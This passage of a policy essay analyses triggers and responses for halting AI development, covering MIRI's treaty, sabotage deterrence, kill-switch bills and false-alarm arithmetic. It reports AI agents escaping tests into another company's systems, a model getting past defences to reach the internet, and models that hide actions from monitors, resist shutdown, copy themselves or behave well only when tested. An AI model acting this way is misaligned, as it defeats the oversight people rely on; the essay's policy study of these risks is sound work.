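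Shortly afterwards, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed applying such rules to the whole industry. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes two principles. Developers would accept adjustable limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and they would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. Common standards would keep careful companies from losing ground to careless ones, a problem Anthropic faced with the pledge it dropped.

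The thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that outsiders cannot check the scores OpenAI has published. The proposal also does not specify how anyone would enforce the limits. Anthropic had meanwhile delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, but said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident.

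### Bans that last until safety is shown

Campaigners want a rule that no company can waive. The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was both strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Tens of thousands of people had signed the statement by the end of the year.

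The statement is close to the strong precautionary principle. It bans the activity without requiring further evidence of harm, and the activity's supporters must satisfy both scientists and the public before it can begin. Expert consensus is easier to reach than proof of zero risk, and scientists have reached it on many difficult questions. But the statement does not specify whose agreement counts or what experiments would produce it, so a developer has no definite test to pass.

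MIRI, the nonprofit that opposes building superintelligence with current methods, has turned this kind of ban into a draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It would regulate training by the total number of arithmetic operations used:

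- Above 10²⁴ operations, the coalition would prohibit new training runs.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²², they could train freely.

The ban would start below the amount of computation used to train models that already existed in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale. The limit is low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because better methods let developers get more ability from the same amount of computation. The second reason is also why the treaty would restrict research.

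To enforce all this, the coalition would locate the world's AI chips and track new ones. It would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to be kept in a monitored building. Countries that refused to cooperate could face sanctions, and the coalition would disrupt dangerous projects if necessary.

MIRI believes that building superintelligence with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone, but its case for the treaty also addresses readers who think the danger is much smaller. MIRI writes that "A 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable" and notes that governments impose strict safety rules on risks hundreds of times less likely, as in the nuclear industry. This is a good argument against doing nothing. It doesn't by itself justify a ban, because governments usually license nuclear reactors rather than prohibit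 them.

Scher and colleagues treat AI differently because they think nobody, including any regulator, knows how to make a superintelligence safe, so a licensing agency would have no reliable test to apply. Their case for a ban depends on this claim as much as on the 10 percent odds. Someone who expects researchers to develop such tests along the way could accept the same odds and still prefer licensing.

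They also consider the treaty's own risks, which a pure worst-case argument would leave out. The treaty would give up some of AI's benefits, impose costs on industry and financial markets, end the American lead and possibly expose secrets during inspections. It might also help authoritarian governments, though they think it would do so less than the present race does. They judge that racing ahead is more dangerous than all of this. They argue that half-measures would fail. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, it would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that even an American–Chinese pause would last only a couple of years without enforcement elsewhere.

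### Deterrence by sabotage

A third proposal relies on threats between governments. In March 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that no great power would let a rival either gain decisive control over superintelligence or lose control of it. A state that bid for dominance could therefore expect others to sabotage its projects. They called this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

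The sabotage might begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run and escalate to physical attacks on data centres. The authors hoped the threat alone would be enough, and recommended steps to keep it stable, such as building data centres far from cities.

Attacking another state because of what its technology could become is the closest parallel in AI policy to preventive war. The early steps would be far less deadly than the invasion of Iraq, so they might be worth taking at a lower probability of disaster. But the attacker would face the same problem of evidence. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they can't show how close the software inside it is to superintelligence, and a suspected government can't easily prove that it has no secret project.

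Even fairly good intelligence could produce many false alarms. Suppose one rival project in 20 is really close to superintelligence, and spies correctly identify 90 percent of these but also raise the alarm about 20 percent of the others. The chance that an alarm is correct is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 0.19

About four attacks in five would hit a project that was nowhere near the danger point.

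Critics of the strategy, including researchers at the RAND Corporation and MIRI, have raised this observation problem and others. Governments could bury or disperse their computers, it is unclear what would provoke an attack, and strikes on a nuclear power could start a nuclear war. A supporter can reply that a treaty needs some way to stop a country that cheats, and that MIRI's draft treaty also allows the coalition to disrupt forbidden projects. Both points are true, but the treaty would first provide inspections and an agreed limit, so a government could show that it was complying.

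### The same trigger with different responses

| Rule | Trigger | Who must prove what | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards | The company cannot rule out that a model would help someone make a weapon of mass destruction | Anthropic, that lighter safeguards are enough | Better security and filters, with the model still on sale |
| OpenAI's measures for Astra | The company cannot rule out Critical hacking ability | OpenAI, that its controls are adequate | A pause in work that lacks those controls |
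| OpenAI's safety cases | Any frontier reinforcement learning run | The training team, that the risk is acceptable | No further training without approval |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Any development of superintelligence | Its supporters, that it is safe and the public wants it | A ban |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training above a fixed size, or research that leads towards superintelligence | Those who want to lift the limits, that the danger has passed | A worldwide ban, with inspections and sanctions |
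| Deterrence by sabotage | A rival seems close to AI dominance | In effect the rival, that it is not | Cyberattacks or, at the extreme, physical ones |

The low triggers in the first two rows are easy to defend because the responses beside them would do little harm if the worry proved wrong. If Astra had turned out to be no better at hacking than earlier models, OpenAI would have lost some weeks of work and kept some useful security improvements. If a foreign government had bombed the data centre because it could not rule out the same capability, it would have killed people and perhaps started a war over a harmless program. A worldwide ban falls between these cases. It would kill nobody directly and governments could lift it, but if it was a mistake, people might lose decades of medical and scientific progress before anyone could show that it was.

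A mild response also gives less protection when the danger is real. OpenAI's new controls in August did not stop a research model from reaching the internet in September, and they had no effect on other companies. People who expect extinction can reasonably complain that mild precautions demand little because they leave most of the risk in place. This is a reason to consider stronger measures, but saying that we "cannot rule out" the danger is not enough evidence to justify them.

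### A duty under international law

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already gives states a positive duty to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They start from the claim that the chance of AI causing extinction is uncertain but not zero. They regard the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law, so they hold that scientific uncertainty cannot excuse inaction. They combine this principle with the right to life in human rights law, which can require governments to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them.

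Druzin and colleagues argue that existing laws don't fulfil this duty. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires that people be able to stop certain systems, but it does not deal directly with extinction, and they doubt that an off switch would work against a very capable system. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 to prevent catastrophic harm from future models, but the governor vetoed it.

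The argument depends on a legal premise that many governments would dispute. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact scope, and in the beef hormone case the World Trade Organization's judges declined to let it override the requirement for a risk assessment. A "non-zero" risk would also fall short of the standard in the *Pfizer* judgment, which ruled out action on a purely hypothetical risk. Advocates now have better evidence than that, since AI agents have broken out of tests and into a real company. This supports concern about losing control of AI systems, but it is still far from evidence of extinction.

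Even if courts accepted the duty, a government could claim to have met it by funding safety research, licensing large models or banning them. The legal argument is therefore more useful for challenging a government that does nothing than for supporting any particular halt.

### Objections to precaution for AI

Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, made an early case against precaution in a 2019 report, arguing that it would slow the adoption of useful AI. They proposed an "innovation principle" under which governments would generally let new technology go ahead and deal with problems as they arose. This is sensible when problems are small and reversible, as with a recommendation system that performs badly. But it assumes that even the worst problems could be corrected afterwards, and people now disagree about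 whether they could.

More recent critics have had to explain the incidents of 2026. Two long-standing defenders of technology, writing in Breakthrough Journal, deny that the agents in the Hugging Face case acted of their own volition. They say earlier training had rewarded undetected cheating, and the agents were then given impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing power and a poorly secured environment. OpenAI had deliberately switched off the safeguards it uses in commercial products. A Bloomberg editorial, reprinted in The Korea Times as *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, likewise blames flaws in oversight and engineering that companies can reduce with known security practices.

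This explanation may well be correct, but it is only partly reassuring. A system that has learned to cheat and conceal it can do damage without motives of its own, and the Breakthrough Journal article says that software need not be autonomous to cause terrible harm. Known practices also proved harder to apply than the editorial implies. OpenAI had spent two months strengthening its defences when a research model got past them in September, and OpenAI's own agents then found previously unknown flaws.

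Breakthrough Journal also points out that every prominent incident happened in training or testing, and compares these tests to flying a prototype aircraft to its limits. The comparison is less reassuring because the agents in July reached another company's systems, so a model can do harm outside the test before anyone releases it.

Another of the journal's objections is that "misalignment" is incoherent, because people call a model misaligned both when it obeys an instruction to make a bioweapon and when it disobeys an instruction not to hack. People do use the word loosely, but a rule can avoid the word by naming the two dangers separately, as OpenAI does when it plans for malicious users and for unauthorised actions by the model itself.

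The critics are more persuasive about extinction. A 2025 RAND study looked for ways AI could kill everyone. It ruled out nuclear war because there are not enough warheads, but considered it plausible that AI could secretly manufacture huge quantities of greenhouse gases. Writers in Breakthrough Journal ask why an AI that could secretly take over so much industry could not also make more warheads. They conclude that extinction is the wrong standard, since an attack that killed hundreds of millions of people would be bad enough to prevent. Someone could accept this and still want strict rules, triggered by what a model can do rather than by whether it might end humanity.

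The editorial adds that experts do not agree that extinction is likely. Under any version of the precautionary principle, that is not a sufficient reason to delay precautions, but it is a better reason to doubt proposals that only a large danger would justify. The editorial recommends outside audits, mandatory disclosure of dangerous capabilities, clearer liability and better defences against cyberattacks. These resemble the precautions that AI companies have adopted or promised, so the disagreement is largely about bans.

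### Ten percent and one percent

MIRI's argument looks like Cheney's, since both name a probability well below one half and call for a drastic response. But MIRI's 10 percent is ten times Cheney's figure, and several prominent people have given odds in that range. Scher and colleagues quote estimates of the chance of catastrophe from the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio (20 percent) and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (10 to 25 percent). If such estimates are right, treating the danger as certain exaggerates it by a factor of 4 to 10, compared with 100 for the one percent doctrine.

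Survey results are less definite than the 10 percent median that Scher cited on TVW. The paper he co-wrote mentions a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI outperforms people at every task. The median answer to that question was therefore below 10 percent, though the median did reach 10 percent on another question in the survey, about losing control of AI. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3 percent, and the median generalist with an excellent forecasting record put it at about 0.4 percent. Druzin and colleagues say that most experts who warn of extinction do not claim it is very likely, only that nobody can dismiss it.

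None of these numbers comes from a validated method. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have not agreed on the best way to estimate AI risk. Engineers can estimate the risk of a reactor accident by breaking it into a sequence of component failures and assigning a probability to each. This works much less well for AI systems, which do many different things in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that nobody listed beforehand. Most studies of catastrophic AI risk describe scenarios without giving them probabilities. The stated odds are informed opinions, so the case for a policy that makes sense at 10 percent but not at 1 percent depends heavily on whose opinion is right.

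The odds also refer to different events. Cheney's 1 percent covered only the first step towards an explosion, while survey respondents consider the whole future of AI, often assuming that developers succeed in building systems that surpass people. Their estimates don't give the probability that one training run or one model will cause a disaster, so a regulator cannot apply the 10 percent to Astra.

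Someone who believes there is a 10 percent chance of extinction doesn't need the one percent doctrine to justify drastic measures, because ordinary expected-value reasoning may be enough if the measures would work. The comparison with the doctrine fits better when an advocate says a ban would be right at any probability above zero, or refuses to consider its possible effects. Scher and colleagues avoid the second mistake by listing their treaty's costs. They come closer to the first when they call a 10 percent chance "unacceptable" before comparing those costs with the risk the treaty would remove.

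## Setting the trigger for an AI halt

A rule for pausing one training run can rely on much weaker evidence than a rule for stopping AI development worldwide, because a mistaken pause does far less harm. Denmark's mink cull went wrong partly because the government gave an irreversible order based on early laboratory results. Other precautions had different faults. By March 2003 there was no test Iraq could pass to avoid invasion, and American presidents have renewed the national emergency declared in September 2001 every year since. The designers of a halt trigger for AI can avoid these faults, but each remedy makes it somewhat easier to miss a real danger.

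### Two responses to the same probability

Suppose AI has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $100 trillion, roughly a year's output of the world economy. A government could order a two-week pause in one large training run, or join other governments in a worldwide halt lasting thirty years. The costs and effects in the table are invented, and the thresholds come from the formula used for the Iraq war, (C + K) / (e × L).

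| | Two-week pause of one run | Thirty-year worldwide halt |
|---|---|---|
| Cost (C) | $0.2 billion | $30 trillion |
| Countervailing risks (K) | $0.1 billion | $10 trillion |
| Share of the risk removed (e) | 0.1% | 80% |
| Threshold probability if the catastrophe costs $100 trillion | 0.3% | 50% |
| Threshold probability if it kills everyone | 0.0006% | 0.1% |

The pause removes only a thousandth of the risk, because it gives one company time to find faults in one model. At a probability of 1 percent, it is still a good bargain, since it prevents an expected $1 billion of harm for $0.3 billion. The halt prevents an expected $800 billion of harm but costs $40 trillion, so it is a very bad bargain.

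The result changes in the last row, where the deaths of 8 billion people, at $6.5 million a life, would be a loss of $52,000 trillion. A 1 percent chance of that loss would justify both responses. The halt's threshold is still about 170 times as high as the pause's, because a larger catastrophe lowers both thresholds in the same proportion. A one in 10,000 chance of extinction, for example, would justify the pause but not the halt. A single trigger for both would therefore either rule out cheap pauses or allow a halt on far too little evidence.

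The case for a halt at a 1 percent risk depends on how much harm the halt would do and how well it would work. If AI would have prevented a million deaths a year, the halt would lead to another 30 million deaths, and the probability of extinction needed to justify it would rise to about 0.6 percent. If secret projects also reduced the share of the risk that the halt removed from 80 percent to 10 percent, the required probability would be about 4.5 percent. Supporters must also compare the halt with milder rules, and credit it only with reducing the risk that would remain under those rules.

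These thresholds can guide a legislator, but "stop when the risk reaches 1 percent" would be a poor rule for an inspector because, as Jackson and colleagues found, researchers have no agreed way to estimate AI risk. A workable trigger therefore has to be something people can observe, such as a test result or an incident.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose that 1 percent of new models are dangerous. A test catches 90 percent of the dangerous ones but also flags 5 percent of the safe ones. For 10,000 models, the results would be:

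| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15 percent, are real. The test is fairly accurate, but safe models are so common that even its small error rate produces hundreds of false alarms.

Halting can be right even when the alarm is probably false. Suppose a dangerous model would do $10 billion of damage through cyberattacks, and a two-week pause to find and fix the problem would prevent 80 percent of it. If the chance that the model is dangerous after an alarm is 0.154, the pause has an expected benefit of 0.154 × 0.8 × $10 billion, or about $1.2 billion. The pause costs $0.3 billion, so the company should go ahead with it. Scrapping the model at a cost of $3 billion would be a mistake, because the expected benefit would be only about $1.5 billion even if this prevented all the damage.

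The company could use the pause to run a second test. If this test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, it will flag 81 of the 90 dangerous models and about 25 of the 495 safe ones. A model that fails both tests has a 77 percent chance of being dangerous, and scrapping it is worth an expected $7.7 billion. A model that fails the first test but passes the second has about a 2 percent chance of being dangerous, so the company could reasonably continue with closer monitoring.

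Requiring two alarms before taking strong action would miss 19 of the 100 dangerous models, compared with 10 for a single alarm, because the second test would clear nine that the first had caught. The second test also adds little if it can fail in the same way as the first; for example, a model that can detect when it is being tested might pass both.

Frequent false alarms can make people ignore real ones. Stern and Wiener warn that after the mistaken claims about Iraq's weapons, other countries might not believe the United States and Britain about a later threat that could be real. Regulators could reduce this problem by announcing beforehand that they expect more than four in five alarms to be false, and by keeping the first response mild enough that people will tolerate the false ones.

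### Matching the response to the evidence

The two-test example suggests a staged response, with a short pause after the first alarm and stronger measures only if better evidence confirms it. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a proposal intended to complement China's AI safety standards, would have developers plan the stages in advance and announce how they will test for dangerous capabilities, which results will trigger a heightened response, and what security measures will follow at each threshold.

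Governments may halt AI systems even without a written plan for doing so. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued export controls that temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which argues for mandatory testing before release, cites the controls as an example of "opaque and ad hoc governance".

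Legislators and officials have proposed formal emergency powers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give them to the secretary of homeland security. UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) is the Labour MP Alex Sobel's proposed amendment to a cybersecurity bill. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a third plan, which California's governor, Gavin Newsom, put forward in November.

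| | US House bill | UK amendment | California plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A serious incident has occurred outside testing | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI has helped compromise a network and that this poses a catastrophic risk | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control |
| Response | Action proportionate to the incident, up to a shutdown | Shutdown of AI systems or data centres | The least restrictive measure that removes the threat |
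| What ends it | Not stated | An incident report and measures to prevent a repeat | The end of the imminent danger |
| Outside check | A federal appeals court | A report to Parliament within seven days | A court |

None of these proposals was law by late November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the House bill was still in committee. The Commons had not considered Sobel's amendment by early June. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* reports that Lord Clement-Jones has proposed similar powers in the House of Lords. The California plan needs legislation.

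The House bill has the most detailed range of responses, which is much better than a choice between doing nothing and switching everything off. The secretary must consider requiring companies to be able to slow a system down, disable one of its capabilities, replace it with an earlier version, suspend it or shut it down. The secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

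The bill's trigger, however, makes nearly the opposite mistake from the one percent doctrine. The secretary can issue an emergency order only after an incident, such as a system resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage. Incidents during testing do not count. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill's introduction, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill might therefore not have covered it.

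California's trigger would let officials act before anything had gone wrong. "Compelling evidence" is a sensible standard for shutting down a system that hospitals or banks rely on, but it is too demanding for a two-week pause. In the example, such a pause was worthwhile when the alarm had only a 15 percent chance of being real.

### A test that ends the halt

Developers need to know what result would let them resume. Otherwise, like Iraq, they face a demand to prove a negative. The UK amendment would require a data centre's operator to report what happened and take measures to prevent it from happening again, but not to show that nothing else could ever go wrong.

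A halt that follows an escape could end after a fixed number of attempts to repeat the escape have failed. Under the 3/n rule used earlier for the plastic softener, 300 independent attempts without an escape would show with 95 percent confidence that the chance of escape is no higher than about 1 percent per attempt. To rule out a chance above one in 1,000, a regulator could ask for 3,000 such attempts.

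Passing the tests would show only that the model had not escaped by the methods people tried. As with chemicals, a regulator should be able to add new methods if it announces them in advance.

Such a test is much harder to write for a worldwide halt. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) would lift their proposed halt when researchers have "justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk", which they think could take decades of research. That phrase describes a goal, and reasonable scientists could disagree for years about whether anyone had reached it. If nobody can specify what would end a halt, governments should treat it as potentially permanent when they weigh its drawbacks. This raises the threshold probability for a halt but doesn't rule one out.

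### An expiry date

A halt ordered on suspicion should also end automatically unless officials produce new evidence. The earlier example suggests a limit of about eight weeks. Pausing after one alarm had an expected benefit of about $1.2 billion and cost $150 million a week, so a longer pause would cost more than the expected benefit. If by then a second test has not confirmed the danger and engineers have found nothing to fix, the company should be able to resume.

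Neither the House bill nor the UK amendment includes an expiry date. California's plan would have officials withdraw an order once the imminent danger had passed. This is better than nothing, but the officials would decide when the danger had passed. They could keep the order in force by saying that some danger remains, as presidents have said about terrorism every September.

Automatic expiry could also release a dangerous model if a committee failed to meet. A law could avoid this by treating suspicion and confirmed failure differently. An order based on one doubtful alarm would lapse after eight weeks, while a model that had failed both tests would stay off until its developer fixed it and it passed.

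A worldwide halt needs a different arrangement, because if it lapsed on a known date, companies and governments would prepare to race as soon as it ended. The governments involved could instead keep the halt in force by default and publish a full review of the evidence every few years. Barnett and Scher give their own proposal a medium rating for the risk of harmful "lock-in", such as a lasting authoritarian regime. Regular reviews would give people a chance to notice if the institutions enforcing the halt had begun serving another purpose.

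### Who raises the alarm, who decides and who reviews

Before the Iraq war, intelligence analysts assumed the worst when estimating the danger, and politicians assumed it again when choosing the response. For an AI halt, one body could run the tests and report the results with their error rates, a second could choose the response, and a third could check both. People who are good at finding dangerous behaviour in a model don't necessarily know how a shutdown would affect hospitals.

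Stern and Wiener offer a model for the reviewer. They wanted a counterterrorism equivalent of the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a small White House office that has reviewed the costs and benefits of proposed federal regulations since 1981 and can send a proposal back if the analysis is poor. Its expert staff would be "not beholden to the missions of the agencies" they reviewed. Stern and Wiener suggested several places to put the new office, including the National Security Council. They also suggested a similar expert staff for the UN Security Council.

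The reviewers would advise the government without binding it. Stern and Wiener argue that an enemy could otherwise attack, knowing that an unfavourable analysis would prevent a response. They would also let some reviews stay secret, although they think publicity encourages better analysis.

The House bill separates these jobs less clearly. The secretary of homeland security determines that an incident has occurred, chooses the response and hears the first appeal. If the secretary does not answer the appeal within five days, the company loses it. The company can then go to court, but the bill does not suspend the order in the meantime. An immediate order makes sense in an emergency, but someone other than the secretary should hear the first appeal.

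Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes a clearer division of work. In its example, resident examiners work alongside a company and follow its new models as they develop. Forty-five days before the company plans to use a model internally, a different team comes from a national laboratory to evaluate it. Each specialist on this team tests for one kind of danger across all the companies, so they can see whether a result is unusual.

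Reviewers also need questions to ask. In 2004 the United Nations High-Level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change proposed five criteria for the Security Council to consider before authorising military force. The criteria can be adapted to an AI halt:

| Criterion | Question about an AI halt |
|---|---|
| Seriousness of threat | Is the danger clear and serious enough to justify this kind of halt? |
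| Proper purpose | Is the main aim to reduce the danger, or to hold back a competitor? |
| Last resort | Would a milder measure, such as disabling one capability, be enough? |
| Proportional means | Is the halt as narrow and short as the danger allows? |
| Balance of consequences | Is the halt likely to work, and to do no more harm than carrying on? |

Asking about a halt's purpose can reveal a problem that the threshold formula misses. If a government orders a halt mainly to help a favoured company, it will probably keep the halt going too long, even if the decision to order it passes a cost-benefit test.

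The "last resort" condition needs more care. The panel wanted leaders to explore every non-military option and have reasonable grounds to believe none would succeed. That standard is right for a war and perhaps for a worldwide halt, but exploring every alternative to a two-week pause could take longer than the pause.

The panel did not expect its criteria to produce agreement with "push-button predictability". A critique published by the Hoover Institution argues that the report ignored the incentives governments respond to. This is a serious problem for a worldwide halt, because the governments answering the questions would include those with the most to gain from the answer. It matters less within one country, where a court can demand the reasons for an order.

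### If the danger grows faster than the stages

The most serious objection to a staged response is that it may come too late. Suppose a first test, a second test and a government decision take six weeks each, or eighteen weeks in total. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on an online forum, estimates that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete doubles about every three and a half months. At that rate, task length would slightly more than double in eighteen weeks, which a careful regulator could allow for. If AI systems began improving themselves and the doubling time fell to two weeks, task length would grow more than 500-fold over the same period.

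Pausing at the first stage is the best protection, because a model that has stopped training doesn't become more capable while officials study it. But a pause doesn't stop other companies, and it may be useless if the model has already copied itself elsewhere. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that, according to California's plan, models already running on independent servers would be hard to disable.

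Stern and Wiener answer a similar objection about terrorism, that stopping to analyse a threat could be fatal. They reply that officials can study hypothetical emergencies in advance and update the analysis quickly when a real one occurs. They would require more analysis when a mistake would be serious and less when the decision is urgent. They also note that the United States and Britain had time for analysis before invading Iraq, since they spent months on diplomacy first.

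This reply works for emergencies that someone has imagined beforehand, but it is weaker for new kinds of failure, which are common in AI. Faster reporting would help with both. The House bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident, which is longer than the two-week pause. According to Al Bayan, California's plan would cut the state's current 15-day limit to 48 hours, or 24 hours when a catastrophe is imminent.

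Governments can also prepare a drastic response without using it. Barnett and Scher call for an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development if political leaders decide to. They argue that even people who doubt their predictions should want this ability. Like Sunstein's options, it costs much less than a halt and keeps the choice open. But it would require extensive monitoring of computer chips, and a government could misuse that monitoring, so the Off Switch needs outside review even before anyone orders a halt.

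### Gaming and capture

Anyone who knows the trigger can try to stay just below it. The House bill covers systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing power, so a company might spend $99 million and make up the difference with better methods. Stern and Wiener describe the same problem in counterterrorism, where attackers switched to larger bombs after governments protected embassies with concrete barriers. Stern and Wiener also warn that if inspectors looked mainly for men from Islamic countries, al-Qaeda might recruit more women.

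Models could also game a test. If some dangerous models learned to behave well during testing, the share the test caught might fall from 90 percent to 45 percent. An alarm would still be useful, with about an 8 percent chance of being real, but a clean result would lose more of its value. Passing the original test lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from one in 100 to about one in 1,000, while passing the weakened test lowers it only to about one in 170. A test that models can fool is therefore especially unsafe for deciding when to end a halt.

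Regulators can make gaming harder by publishing the standard but keeping the test questions secret, and by using several indicators at once. The House bill adds two useful safeguards: it requires the secretary to update the definition of covered systems every year, and it counts it as an incident when a system hides its abilities from a monitor outside of testing. These measures won't stop every evasion, but keeping the trigger secret would be worse, because companies could not prepare to meet it and officials could change it to suit their purposes.

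Some critics think the existing triggers are so vague that nobody would need to game them. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, another version of the forum post, argues that nobody can measure the signs of danger in OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement. It proposes a halt once an independent body finds that AI systems can complete, half the time, tasks that take skilled people two months. A fixed number is harder to explain away, though the post admits that two months is somewhat arbitrary. Evaluators would also need a large set of tasks that long, which would be slow and expensive to build.

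Independent evaluators may still come to share the interests of the companies they test, especially if they depend on those companies for access or future jobs. Poor funding makes this more likely. According to Third Way, the federal centre that tests AI models has a budget of $15 million, which is too little to assess them reliably. Reviewers can also raise too many alarms if their agency gains money and influence from each one.

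Separate bodies reduce this danger because a company or agency would have to influence all of them. Evaluators who test every company depend less on any one of them, and publishing the reasons for each decision lets outsiders notice when similar models are treated differently. There is little direct evidence of how well these protections would work for AI, and a determined government could appoint allies to all three bodies. Frazier (2026) warns in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it is still dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. Until legislators answer those questions, a broad shutdown power is easier to abuse than a narrow one.

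### When a stricter rule is justified

Some dangers leave no time to confirm an alarm before acting on it. If monitors detect signs that a model is copying itself to outside computers, the first alarm justifies an automatic stop, even if most such alarms are false. A false alarm wastes a few hours of work, while an escaped copy may be impossible to recall. The developer has the records and can examine the model, so it should have to explain the alarm before restarting.

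A stricter rule could also be justified if tests stopped working. If a test flagged half of the dangerous models and half of the safe ones, an alarm would leave the probability at its starting 1 percent, and more testing of the same kind would not help. A government would have to decide from its general view of the risk. If it thought continued training carried a 1 percent chance of extinction, the first table would support a worldwide halt without an alarm about any particular model, provided the halt would work and milder rules would not.

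This is the best argument for a halt like the one Barnett and Scher propose. It still depends on comparing the halt with the alternatives, so it doesn't require treating a small chance as certain. Better tests would weaken it. A government that accepted the argument would have good reason to spend heavily on developing those tests during the halt, since they offer the clearest way to end the halt.
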